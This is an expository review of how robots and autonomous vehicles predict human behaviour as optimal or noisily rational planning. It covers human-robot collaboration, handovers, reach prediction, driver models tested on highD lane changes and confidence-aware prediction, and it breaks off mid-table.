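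Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) ran an online experiment, reported in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They recruited 234 people and excluded 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error, leaving 196 for analysis. Each person worked with a simulated robot to complete five or six jobs scattered around a shared screen as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the jobs alone, but others needed both to be there at the same time. The task is a two-player version of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places.

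Participants worked with three robots, which all began with the best joint plan for the whole trial.

- The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless that plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot made a new joint plan each time the person reached a job.
- The predictive robot made a new joint plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the software told the predictive robot which job the person had clicked on. For the others, the robot had to infer the job from the person's movement. It updated the probability of each possible goal *g* with

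new *P*(*g*) ∝ old *P*(*g*) × exp(*β V*(*g*)),

where *V*(*g*) is higher the closer the person's latest step has brought them to *g*, and *β* sets how reliably people are assumed to head for their goal. This is the noisily rational rule again. The robot then took the most probable goal as the person's next job and planned everything else around it. The person's figure moved along a curve, which made the inference harder, and the robot had the wrong goal in mind 27 per cent of the time.

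| Comparison | Time to finish a trial | Jobs the robot did alone, of 39 | Average rating, 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against fixed | 0.52 s faster | 1.2 more | 0.72 higher |
| Predictive (inferring the goal) against reactive | 0.47 s faster | 4.0 more | 0.91 higher |
| Predictive (told the goal) against reactive | 0.69 s faster | 2.3 more | 1.44 higher |

The ratings covered fluency, trust, capability, the robot's contribution and how well it understood the person's goals. Participants also preferred the predictive robots when asked to choose, and this preference grew with experience.

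The time savings are small and depend partly on the choice of layouts. Liu and colleagues picked 15 layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform very differently, though not always in the predictive robot's favour. The clock also stopped while people chose their next job, so the times leave out any effect on how long they had to think. The number of jobs the robot did is a less reliable measure of help, because the robot that inferred goals did more than the one that knew them. Liu and colleagues suspect it sometimes guessed wrong and went to do another job as a result.

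### Why replanning makes up for a wrong model

All three robots used a model in which the person would plan perfectly from then on. The reactive and predictive robots did better because they corrected the plan more often, not because their model of people was better.

Suppose a person and a robot start side by side, halfway between two jobs that are each 4 seconds away. The joint plan sends the robot left and the person right, but the person goes left. If the robot notices only when they both arrive, one of them must cross to the other job, and the trial takes 12 seconds. If it notices after 1 second and turns round, the trial takes 6. The assumption of perfect planning is wrong in both cases, but noticing early reduces the delay from 8 seconds to 2.

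Liu and colleagues compare this with model predictive control, where an engineer can use a rough model of a machine because each new plan starts from the machine's true state. They suggest two further reasons, which they did not test. Each new plan aims for the best result still possible, so the person gets another chance to act optimally. People may also expect a partner to behave roughly rationally, in which case the robot's new plan is likely to match what they expect.

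Unlike in Fisac and colleagues' simulated car, a mistaken prediction in the shared task doesn't carry over from one plan to the next, because a job leaves the list once the person has done it and the predictive robot builds the person's apparent goal into its next plan. A mistake also causes a short detour rather than a crash, and the person is trying to help.

Replanning doesn't help when the robot can't undo its action. For example, once a person has taken a mug from the robot, the robot can't change how they are holding it, even if the grip will be awkward later. The robot has to predict how the person will grip the mug before offering it.

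### The myopic collaborator

Dragan's alternative model keeps the shared reward but assumes that the person considers only the present step. If *r* is the reward for one step, the person's action at time *t* is

*u*ₜ\*(*q*ₜ) = the *u*ₜ that maximises *r*(*s*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *u*ₜ),

and the robot's plan is

*q*\* = the *q* that maximises *R*(*s*₀, *q*, *u*\*(*q*)).

The robot still plans to the end of the task. This is the nested problem from the driving work, except that the robot and the person share the same reward and the person's horizon is much shorter than the robot's. In a handover, the person's horizon is a single decision, the choice of a grasp, and has no fixed length in seconds.

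Dragan describes a study in which participants took an object from a robot and put it down at a set place. The reward was the negative of an ergonomic cost, which measures how uncomfortable a person's arm posture is. A perfect planner would consider both the posture when taking the object and the posture when putting it down. In the model, people consider only the first. Someone who plans this way may have to regrasp an object, such as a mug, before putting it down.

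The person can take the mug by its handle or around its body, and the robot chooses which way to turn it. The invented costs below show how the robot can help.

| How the robot offers the mug | Person's grasp | Cost at handover | Cost at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards the person | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Handle towards the person | Body | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Handle away from the person | Handle | 6 | 6 | 12 |
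| Handle away from the person | Body | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A robot that assumes a perfect collaborator offers the object's handle, expecting the person to take the body for a total cost of 4. A myopic person takes the handle instead, because its immediate cost is 1 rather than 2, and the total rises to 7. A robot with the myopic model turns the handle away, so that the body is easier to take at that moment. The person takes it, and the total is 5, which is higher than the best possible 4 but doesn't depend on the person's foresight.

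The researchers modelled the choice of grasp as probabilistic and had the robot minimise the expected cost. Under the noisily rational rule and the costs in the table, a myopic person takes the handle 73 per cent of the time when the robot offers it, for an average total cost of 6.2. If the robot turns the handle away, the person takes the body 95 per cent of the time, and the average total cost falls to 5.3.

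In simulation and with real participants, the robot shifted people towards better grasps. This shows that how a robot holds an object affects how people take it, but it is weak evidence that people are myopic, because in the example a far-sighted person would also take the body when the handle is turned away. The two kinds of person differ only when the robot offers the handle, so an experiment would need to include that case to test the assumption. Wrongly assuming that a person is myopic also makes the handover worse for them, since turning the handle away raises a far-sighted person's total from 4 to 5.

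### Predicting a reach by replanning it

A robot that shares a table with someone also has to predict where the person's arm will be during the next second. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson treated each reach as a plan that minimises an unknown cost, first in *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control* and then in a larger study, *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016). Inverse optimal control is another name for IRL, usually with costs in place of rewards.

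They recorded pairs of people standing shoulder to shoulder, each placing coloured balls on pegs in a set order. The body model had 23 joint movements, and a reach of about 1 second contained 100 points. The cost was a weighted sum of features, including the movement's smoothness and 16 distances between the two people's joints. The 2016 version added the distance from a resting posture. The program fitted the weights by sampling random smooth variations of each recorded reach, as Wu and colleagues did for driving. It also made shorter copies of each reach by moving the starting point forward 0.1 seconds at a time, so the fit included the partly finished reaches that someone who replans would face.

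The program predicts a reach as follows.

1. It plans a path from the arm's present posture to the goal, treating the other person as motionless.
2. It moves the modelled arm a short way along that path.
3. It updates the other person's position and plans the rest of the reach again.

In the shared task, Liu and colleagues' robot replanned to correct its mistakes about the person. Mainprice and colleagues instead assume that the person replans, and that this is how people adapt to a partner's movements. Each plan runs to the end of the reach, so the modelled person isn't short-sighted. The horizon starts at about 1 second and shrinks as the hand approaches the goal.

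The table gives average errors from the 2016 study. "Smoothness only" is a simple cost function that ignores the other person. Each error is the sum of the distances between the predicted and recorded movements after aligning them in time. The errors are useful for comparing methods but don't convert into centimetres.

| Test and measure | Learned cost, one plan | Learned cost, replanning | Smoothness only, one plan | Smoothness only, replanning |
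|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reaches to one area, hand | 17.8 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Seven reaches to one area, joints | 61.3 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| 20 reaches by several people, hand | 9.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 20 reaches by several people, joints | 46.0 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 40.3 |

The learned cost usually predicted reaches better than smoothness alone, but not for the joints in the more varied set of reaches. Replanning made little difference. In the 2015 study, which used seven reaches, it slightly increased the joint error of predictions made with the learned cost, from 31.0 to 35.3. In most of these reaches the two people interfered little with each other, so there was little to adapt to.

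Replanning improved the prediction of one reach, which Mainprice and colleagues chose because the partner got in the way. A single plan sent the predicted arm through the partner's arm. Replanning avoided this and reduced the error from 52.9 to 44.9 on one measure and from 49.2 to 36.2 on the other. The two papers differ on which pair of figures is for the hand and which is for the joints. The evidence for replanning comes from a single movement, and the program had the partner's true position at each update.

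Mainprice and colleagues then replaced one of the people with a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which moved through a fixed sequence that often blocked the workspace. Fifteen participants produced 2,120 usable reaches over eight runs each. Without replanning, the weights learned from pairs of people predicted these reaches better than the hand-set costs in every run. The predictions were worst in the first run, when people hesitated near the robot, and improved as they got used to it. A model in which the hand always continues to its goal can't predict a pause. The robot didn't use the predictions to choose its movements, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made it a better partner.

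#### Letting the task set the horizon

When a person and a robot arm move the same object, the robot needs to know how long the movement will take as well as its path. van Hall, Haninger and Peternel (2026), in *Human Sensorimotor Model Adaptation to Account for Robot Accuracy and Speed Augmentation*, model the person as an optimal planner and get the horizon from Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long people take to reach a target:

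*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W* + 1),

where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* describe the person. Dividing *T* by the length of a time step gives the number of steps to plan. For example, if *a* is 0.1 seconds and *b* is 0.15, moving 30 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide takes 0.7 seconds.

The robot precisely controls the movement towards the work surface, while the person decides where on the surface to go. Because the robot handles much of the accuracy, the person may be able to move faster than usual, so the robot updates *a* and *b* after every movement. If *b* falls to 0.1, the horizon in the example shrinks to 0.5 seconds. Van Hall and colleagues showed that the method runs fast enough to use during a task and can speed up movements, but they say it still needs thorough studies with people.

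This horizon is the time a movement takes, and it doesn't show whether the person is thinking beyond that movement. The same is true of the reaches in Mainprice and colleagues' work. A person can plan a reach to its end and still ignore how the grasp will affect the next movement. The handover model assumes this kind of short-sightedness.

*Collaborative Interaction Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork* is closer to the receding-horizon driver models. It uses model predictive control to plan the robot's movement and predict the person's at the same time, assuming that each will affect the other. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests its predictions on simulated human reaches. These come from a model of an arm whose controller is an optimal planner, so they can't show whether real people plan that way.

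### Who decides what is good for the person?

A robot that steers a short-sighted person relies on an estimate of what that person will want later. If the estimate is incomplete, the robot can mistake a sensible choice for a short-sighted one.

Suppose the mug in the earlier example is full of hot tea, which adds 5 to the cost of holding it around the body. With the handle towards the person, the total cost is now 7 for taking the handle and 9 for taking the body, so a far-sighted person takes the handle. A robot whose cost function doesn't include heat interprets this as myopia and turns the handle away. This raises the person's lowest possible total cost from 7 to 10, although the robot's model predicts that turning the handle helps. The same thing happens if the person wants to drink the tea instead of putting the mug on the shelf.

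Bestick, Pandya and colleagues raise part of this objection to their own earlier work in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*. They had given the robot a cost function that seemed reasonable, without knowing whether it was right even for an average person. People also differ in strength, and age, injury or disability can limit how they move. So they had the robot learn each person's cost function from the grasps that person chose. The function measured a posture's squared distance from the person's most comfortable posture, with a separate weight for each joint.

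A study with five people compared two ways for a robot to choose how to offer an object. A passive robot always offered the object in the way it currently estimated would be most comfortable. An active robot chose the offer it expected to learn the most from. The active robot predicted new grasps better after one or two handovers, but the passive one soon caught up. The passive robot identified only two comfortable postures across the five people, while the active robot identified four. Always offering what seems comfortable can hide the differences between people, because it gives them little reason to choose differently.

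Four of the five participants preferred the passive robot. But everyone worked with the active robot first, and it always handed them bicycle handlebars, while the passive robot always handed them a bicycle lock. The preference could be due to practice or to the object handed over.

A steering robot has the same difficulty learning that it is wrong, because if it always turns the handle away, it rarely finds out who would have taken the handle, or why. Learning a cost function from people's grasps doesn't show whether they plan ahead either, because the method assumes that people choose whatever is comfortable at the handover. If someone accepts an awkward grasp to make the next movement easier, the robot will infer that they find the awkward posture comfortable. A better test would be to offer the same mug hot and cold. A far-sighted person who took the handle only because of the heat would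 switch to the body when the mug was cold, and a myopic person would not.

An incomplete cost function does more harm in the handover robot than in prediction, because the robot uses the function to decide what is good for someone. Mainprice and colleagues only want to predict reaches, so they accept that their weights are uninformative if the person's real criterion isn't among the features.

Even a correct objective for a single handover may be too narrow. *Imposing Motion Variability for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* compared a robot that varied where it handed over objects with an "overassistive" one that limited how much the receiver had to move. Varying the position made people move their bodies more and improved standard indicators of posture risk. A robot that minimises effort at the handover and at the shelf plans further ahead than a myopic person, but it still doesn't plan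 for a whole day's work. People may also care about more than their posture. *Maximising Coefficiency of Human Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* warns that a robot that puts too much weight on the receiver's physical convenience may move slowly and unnaturally, and seem less safe.

A robot has less to guess if the person says what the object is for. The robot in *Intent-Handover* (2025) takes a spoken or written request, predicts how the person will hold the object for that use, and chooses a grip that leaves the part they will hold free. A study with 30 participants supported the idea that people trust the robot more when the object arrives in a position that is easy to use. The robot can learn from a request that a mug is for drinking and not for the shelf, but it won't learn how much the person minds a hot mug or a twisted wrist unless they think to mention it.

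## What happens when the model is tested on real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues showed that their planner could make people brake or change lane in a simulator, but they did not check its driver model against ordinary traffic. Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt that model and fitted it to lane changes on German motorways. They argue that engineers should run such a check before they put a driver model in a car. A planner that acts on false predictions can annoy or endanger other drivers, and replaying recordings is cheaper and safer than a road trial.

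### A test in two stages

The recordings come from highD, a public collection of drone footage from six places in Germany. The drivers did not know anyone was filming, so they had no reason to change how they drove. Siebinga and colleagues preferred highD to NGSIM, a collection of US highway recordings, because NGSIM's fixed cameras give less precise positions.

The test used every single lane change to the left in 57 of the 60 recordings, 5,581 in all. It excluded lane changes to the right because German drivers have to use the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward function has no feature for traffic rules.

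Siebinga and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. They then placed a model car at the recorded starting position and let it drive for as long as the person had. The model planned 0.2 seconds ahead and was given the future paths of all neighbouring cars. The researchers call this a best case because each model was tested on the same scene it was fitted to.

The test first checks which manoeuvre the model car makes. If people also make that manoeuvre, the test then checks how the model car carries it out. Siebinga and colleagues separate the two stages because the average distance between predicted and real paths can be small even when the prediction includes a crash. For example, if two cars, each 2 metres wide, are in the middle of neighbouring 4-metre lanes, a prediction that places one car 2.1 metres too far towards the other makes them collide. A prediction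 that is half a second late at 30 metres per second is off by 15 metres but may be harmless. Measured by distance alone, the prediction with the collision is more accurate.

### Which manoeuvre the model made

The fit failed on 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes. The other 3,279 gave these results.

| What the model car did | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
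| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

None of the people collided or left the road. If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced 24 per cent of the lane changes.

Siebinga and colleagues ranked collisions above the other labels, so a model car that changed lane and then hit something was labelled only as a collision. They did this because an autonomous car that predicts a collision will try to avoid it, whatever else it predicts the driver will do.

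In 97 per cent of the failed fits, the speed weight had at least ten times as strong a pull on the search at its starting point as any other weight. The pull was towards a positive value, which would mean that the driver likes to be away from their preferred speed. None of 100 randomly chosen successful fits showed this pattern.

A simplified calculation suggests why the fits could fail. If speed were the only feature, Levine and Koltun's formula would give a best weight of −1/(2*d*²), where *d* is the typical difference between the driver's actual and preferred speed. The preferred speed was each driver's highest recorded speed, so most drivers were below it most of the time. A driver who is typically 4 metres per second below it gets a weight of −0.03, which is so close to zero that a search with large steps can overshoot into positive values, where the formula breaks down. Siebinga and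 colleagues suggest that the fits might have succeeded with only negative speed weights allowed. Some of the 2,302 failures may therefore be due more to the search method than to how the drivers behaved.

### How the model changed lane

For the second stage, Siebinga and colleagues used two measures from driving research. The time gap is how long a car would take, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the car in front. The inverse time to collision is the closing speed divided by that distance. It is zero when the two speeds match and rises as the situation becomes more urgent.

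| At the moment of the lane change | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inverse time to collision | 0.19 per second | 0.47 per second |
| Time to collision at that value | 5.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Mean time gap | 1.05 s | 0.85 s |

At the average speed in the recordings, 29.7 metres per second, the two time gaps correspond to about 31 and 25 metres.

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small compared with the variation between lane changes (0.30 and 0.23 standard deviations). For inverse time to collision, this effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 per second, nearly five times the human mean. A minority of extremely late lane changes probably accounts for much of the difference, and the model's typical lane change may have been closer to the human ones than the means suggest.

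The models that stayed in their lane followed the car in front differently from people. In 55 examples from elsewhere in the recordings, people let the gap vary around a distance they seemed to prefer. Most of the model cars closed in and tailgated.

An autonomous car that wrongly expects drivers to leave very small gaps may become too cautious. If it wrongly expects a driver to stay in the next lane, it may accelerate and cause a crash when the driver pulls out in front of it.

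### Gains that come after the horizon ends

Siebinga and colleagues watched a random selection of the model cars to find out what had gone wrong and identified two causes. They don't say how many of the failures each accounts for.

One cause is the short horizon. In 0.2 seconds, a car closing on a truck at 5 metres per second gets only 1 metre nearer to it. The benefit of entering a crowded left lane to pass the truck comes seconds later, so the model can't reproduce that lane change unless the driver likes being close to other cars.

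Forty per cent of the models changed lane because they followed the slope of the reward at their present position, which is about all a planner can do in a fifth of a second. The penalty for being close to the car in front decreases to either side of it, so when that car is near enough, following the slope takes the model car out of its lane.

A rough calculation shows how near. Let *w* be the weight on keeping to the middle of the lane and *W* the penalty for being exactly where the other car is. With a closeness penalty that has standard deviations of 15 metres along the road and 1.4 metres across it, and with all other features ignored, the model car starts to leave the middle of its lane when

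*W* exp(−*x*²/450) > 0.55 *w*,

where *x* is the distance in metres between the centres of the two cars. If *W* is twice *w*, the car starts to move out at 24 metres. If they are equal, it waits until 16 metres, and if *W* is less than about half of *w*, it never moves out. People crossed the lane marking with an average gap of about 31 metres, or roughly 36 metres between centres. To start moving at that distance, the model needs a *W* about ten times as large as *w*. Unless the fit produces a high collision weight, the model will change lane late or not at all.

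### A penalty with a fixed shape

The other cause is the collision feature, which tends to produce a low weight. Siebinga and colleagues explain the problem using one of their recordings, in which a driver moves left into a lane where another car is close by.

1. The driver goes from a place with a low closeness penalty to one with a higher penalty.
2. The designers chose the shape of the penalty in advance, so the fit can change only its weight.
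3. The lower the weight, the less costly the driver's move appears, so the fit settles on a low weight.
4. In the replay, moving left still costs the model car something and gains it nothing within 0.2 seconds, so it stays in its lane.
5. The model car catches up with the car in front. With such a low collision weight, it does not avoid that car and drives into it.

The last step is possible because the penalty rises smoothly to a limited maximum, with nothing extra for actual contact. A model driver with enough weight on speed will therefore collide.

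Siebinga and colleagues attribute the model's errors more to its features than to its weights. They would expect the same features with hand-picked weights to cause errors mainly in the timing of lane changes. Fitting the weights made the errors worse, because it compensated for the badly shaped penalty by making the modeled driver nearly indifferent to collisions.

A penalty based only on distance is the same for a car 30 metres ahead whether the gap is closing at 10 metres per second or not at all. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing it with one based on time to collision. Because time to collision involves a prediction, it would also partly make up for the short horizon.

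### Was the test fair to the model?

The rebuilt model's horizon was 0.2 seconds, probably shorter than the original's, which would be 0.5 seconds if each step lasted 0.1 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues list the very short horizon as a limitation and leave longer ones to later work.

A horizon of half a second is still far too short to include the benefit of overtaking a distant truck, but it could make the model brake more. If a driver who is already below their preferred speed brakes at a constant rate, the summed loss of speed over a horizon of *T* seconds grows with *T*², while the summed gain in distance from the car in front grows with *T*³. With the same weights, closeness therefore counts 2.5 times as much relative to speed at 0.5 seconds as at 0.2. Some of the collisions could be due to the horizon rather than the shape of the penalty, but the test can't separate the two because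 it used the same horizon throughout.

The fit and the replay also used different controls. In the fit, the modelled driver sets the car's speed directly, because the recordings contain no direct measurements of acceleration. In the replay, the driver sets the acceleration, so speed changes gradually. By the same reasoning as before, this cuts the influence of closeness, relative to speed, to roughly two-thirds of what it was in the fit. Siebinga and colleagues defend the simpler controls by arguing that the fit only has to learn the reward, but a reward learned with one set of controls may not suit another.

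The replay was also much longer than the predictions the model was built for. An average recording of 14 seconds takes about 350 plans, each starting from where the previous one left the model car. In Sadigh and colleagues' planner, each prediction covers only the short horizon, and the next starts from the driver's true position, so errors have less time to build up. The 26.7 per cent therefore counts against using the model to predict a whole lane change, but it is not the rate at which that planner would wrongly predict a crash.

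The neighbouring cars also could not respond to the model car, because they repeated their recorded movements. If the model car slowed down where the person had not, a car behind might have run into it instead of braking. But the collisions that Siebinga and colleagues describe were with the car in front, so this probably explains only some of the 875.

Each model learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues expect that more recordings would help only slightly, because the features would still be wrong, but they did not test this. A recording of the same driver following another car at a steady distance would be evidence that the driver dislikes being close to other cars, and should raise the collision weight. It would also make the lane change harder to explain, so extra data might reduce crashes without producing more correct lane changes.

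The scoring allowed only one right answer per scene. In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, from a later part of the same research project, Siebinga (2024) found that drivers in similar scenes choose different manoeuvres and carry out the same manoeuvre differently. Some of the 593 models that stayed behind the car in front may therefore have produced a manoeuvre that another driver would have chosen, even if they then followed too closely.

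The scoring was lenient in another respect, because every recording contained a lane change and a program that always predicted one would have scored 100 per cent. The test doesn't show how often the model would predict a lane change when the driver stays in lane. Siebinga and colleagues also didn't compare the model with a simpler one, such as one that assumes constant speed. And because they didn't connect it to an autonomous car's planner, they can't say which errors a planner could tolerate.

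Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test with a longer horizon. Siebinga's dissertation repeats the conclusion that the model generalises poorly to real driving, then turns to a model of merging built on communication between drivers. One reason Siebinga gives is that people do not optimise their behaviour at every moment. If that is right, a longer horizon alone would not fix the model.

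In the closest later work, Kim and colleagues and *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* used horizons of 2 seconds or more, but only in a driving game and a simulator. In 2025, Scarì and colleagues found that engineers were still developing planners of this kind largely in isolation from research on how people interact with automated vehicles.

### Other comparisons with recorded traffic

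Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, tested a related model on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. Their drivers also maximise a learned reward, but each may care about the other driver's reward as well:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other driver's reward.

The angle *φ* is the driver's social value orientation, a measure from psychology. At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° the driver weighs both drivers' rewards equally, and at −45° the driver is competitive, wanting to do better than the other. The software looks for an equilibrium in which neither driver leads, because Schwarting and colleagues think that in many traffic situations it is unclear who the leader would be.

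They compared the predicted positions with the real ones and scaled the mean squared error so that the simplest method scores 1.

| How the model predicts the merge | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers react to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Drivers react, with the best fixed orientation for each encounter | 0.821 |
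| Drivers react, with an orientation that the software keeps re-estimating | 0.753 |

Modelling the drivers' reactions reduced the error by only 5 per cent. Most of the total 25 per cent reduction came from letting the orientation vary. That total applies to squared distances and corresponds to about 13 per cent in distance. Because the errors are relative, they don't show whether the predictions were off by centimetres or metres. The article also gives the horizon only as a symbol, so its length in seconds is unknown.

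Letting a driver's orientation change at any moment gives the model more freedom to fit each encounter. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues illustrate, the driver in the through lane looks selfish after 2 seconds and leaves no room. By 5 seconds the driver has dropped back and looks more generous, but after the merge the driver closes the gap and looks selfish again. The driver's concern for others may have risen and fallen within seconds. But a selfish driver might also drop back after realising that the other car was about to run out of road, and in that case the change in orientation would reflect foresight rather than concern for others.

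Siebinga and colleagues consider average errors like these rudimentary evidence because the averages don't show how often the model predicted a collision or put the cars in the wrong order. Their own two-stage test was designed for the same reason.

Other work also suggests that one fixed reward function can't cover all driving. A 2020 study by Naumann and colleagues, cited by Siebinga and colleagues, used inverse reinforcement learning to compare how well different cost functions explain and imitate human driving, and found substantial differences between driving scenarios. Even within lane changes, fixed weights may be too rigid. Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Inverse Optimal Control for Lane-Change Costs in Automated Driving*, fitted cost functions to a large set of real lane changes and reconstructed the lane changes more accurately when a neural network could vary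 the weights. More flexible functions usually reconstruct data better, so this does not prove that drivers' preferences change during a lane change.

Fitting the weights does not always make a model worse. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared a learned cost function with one that an expert had tuned by hand, and the learned one chose plans much more like human driving. Its cost function only has to rank a set of candidate plans. If the candidates are sensible, a low collision weight can cause fewer problems than in Siebinga and colleagues' replay, where the model car was free to drive anywhere.

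*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also ranks candidate trajectories, and Siebinga and colleagues point to its speed-based risk measures as an alternative to distance. As the model was fitted to 35 NGSIM trajectories, it gave more probability to candidates close to what the driver had done. This result is encouraging for the features, but ranking candidates is a much easier test than driving freely for 14 seconds.

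Some tests on real traffic are too small to support firm conclusions. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (2023) fitted rewards to whole lane changes from NGSIM and highD, but its highD test set contained only eight lane changes. The two models' average errors on those eight differed by 6 per cent, far less than the errors varied between lane changes.

Evidence on horizon length comes from *CarPlanner* (2025), which describes training an autonomous car's planner with horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 8 seconds. Longer horizons worked better, and the planner trained with 1 second did badly at every horizon in the tests. This shows that a car may need to plan several seconds ahead to drive well, but not how far ahead human drivers plan.

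The same work also shows that relying on predicted reactions can be risky. When the training simulation let other road users respond to the car, the planner learned to try to move forward as if pedestrians would yield.

### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's autonomous test cars, a Lexus, acted on a similar assumption, that an approaching bus would stop. The car was preparing to turn right off a major road in Mountain View, California. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016), it detected sandbags around a storm drain at the intersection, let several vehicles pass, and then eased back towards the centre of the lane.

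The bus kept going at about 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), and the car hit its side at about 2 miles per hour (3 km/h). Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted at least some of the responsibility. Pritchard (2016), in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, reported that this appeared to be the first accident one of the company's cars had caused.

In its monthly report, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Google self-driving car collides with bus*, Google adds that the test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. Google supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay where it was. This resembles the mistake Fisac and colleagues warn about, which is to plan the car's move on the assumption that the other driver foresees it and will make way.

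The news reports don't describe how Google's software predicted that the bus would stop, and there is no public evidence that it used a learned reward or a receding-horizon driver model. The collision therefore shows what can happen when a car relies on someone else to yield, but it doesn't test the models in Sadigh and colleagues' work. A more human-like prediction might not have prevented it, since the person in the car also expected the bus to stop.

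Afterwards, Google changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield than other vehicles. A planner can also guard against such mistakes by giving its predictions less weight. When Fisac and colleagues lowered their planner's confidence in its model of the driver, the simulated car overtook less readily, because the planner assigned a higher probability to the driver doing something unexpected and causing a collision.

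## Detecting a wrong model, and the rival ways to predict people

A planner can use a person's recent movements to estimate how well its driver model fits them, so designers don't have to fix in advance how much the planner relies on the model. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method for a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking.

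### Measuring confidence from surprises

The drone's software assumes that the person walks straight to a known goal. It predicts each step with the noisily rational rule, but first multiplies *Q*, the total reward for taking the step and then walking straight to the goal, by a coefficient *β*. The predicted person almost always takes the best step when *β* is high, and is equally likely to take any step when *β* is zero. Researchers usually call *β* the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the software's confidence in its model. Someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, even if the model doesn't include the spill and so can't account for the detour.

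The software keeps a probability *b*(*β*) for each of about ten values of *β* and updates it after every step:

new *b*(*β*) = *P*(*u* | *x*, *β*) *b*(*β*) / Σ *P*(*u* | *x*, *β′*) *b*(*β′*),

where *P*(*u* | *x*, *β*) is the predicted chance of step *u* from position *x*.

As an invented example, suppose the person is 4 metres from the goal and takes 1-metre steps forwards, backwards, left or right. The reward is minus the distance walked, so *Q* is −4 for a step forwards, about −5.1 for a step sideways and −6 for a step backwards. The software considers only *β* = 2 and *β* = 0.1, and starts with a probability of 80 per cent for *β* = 2. The person then steps to the left. The chance of that step is 8.6 per cent if *β* is 2 and 24.8 per cent if it is 0.1, so the new probability of *β* = 2 is

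0.8 × 0.086 / (0.8 × 0.086 + 0.2 × 0.248) = 0.58.

The table shows how the predictions change after this step and another one to the left.

| | Probability that *β* = 2 | Predicted chance of a step forwards | Predicted chance of a step backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sidesteps | 80% | 71% | 6% |
| After one | 58% | 57% | 10% |
| After two | 25% | 38% | 18% |

The uncertainty builds up over several predicted steps, so the area where the person might be grows and the drone has to leave more room. If the person then steps forwards, the probability of *β* = 2 rises back to 45 per cent.

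Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which rejected any point on its path where the chance of a collision exceeded 1 per cent. They compared a drone that updated *β* with two that kept it fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people avoided a spill that was missing from the software's model, the updating drone usually kept farther away and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

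The two fixed values are extremes, so the test doesn't show how much the method improves on a moderate fixed value. The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues rely on replanning to correct for this. They also assume the person doesn't react to the drone, whereas a model for merging has to predict how drivers react to each other.

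*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to people who do react. The software infers how closely a person follows a game-theoretic model and uses this to narrow the actions that a safety monitor must guard against. On recorded traffic, the monitor was less conservative than traditional ones.

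If a person has several possible goals, turning towards a different one should change the software's estimate of the goal without reducing its confidence in the model. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the goal and *β* together. The software creates many simulated copies of the person, gives each a goal and a *β* drawn according to their current estimated probabilities, and moves the copies at random according to the choice rule. The places they reach form the prediction. By running the copies in parallel on a graphics processor, the software makes 125 predictions a second, 300 times as many as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Lu and colleagues used it to steer a real robot among several people, whereas earlier demonstrations had slow robots and at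 most two people.

Low confidence shows that a model is failing, but not why or what the person will do instead. Suppose software uses a model with a half-second horizon to predict a driver who pulls out early to pass a distant truck. The move looks like a mistake under the model, so the software lowers *β* and gives more probability to every other action, including braking and swerving. This is safer than a confident wrong prediction, but the model still can't predict that the driver is about to overtake. Wrong weights or a missing feature would also lower *β*.

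### Using the expensive model only when it helps

A planner can also switch models when the current one isn't good enough. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues give an autonomous car three models of a human driver.

| What the model assumes | Relative planning time |
|---|---|
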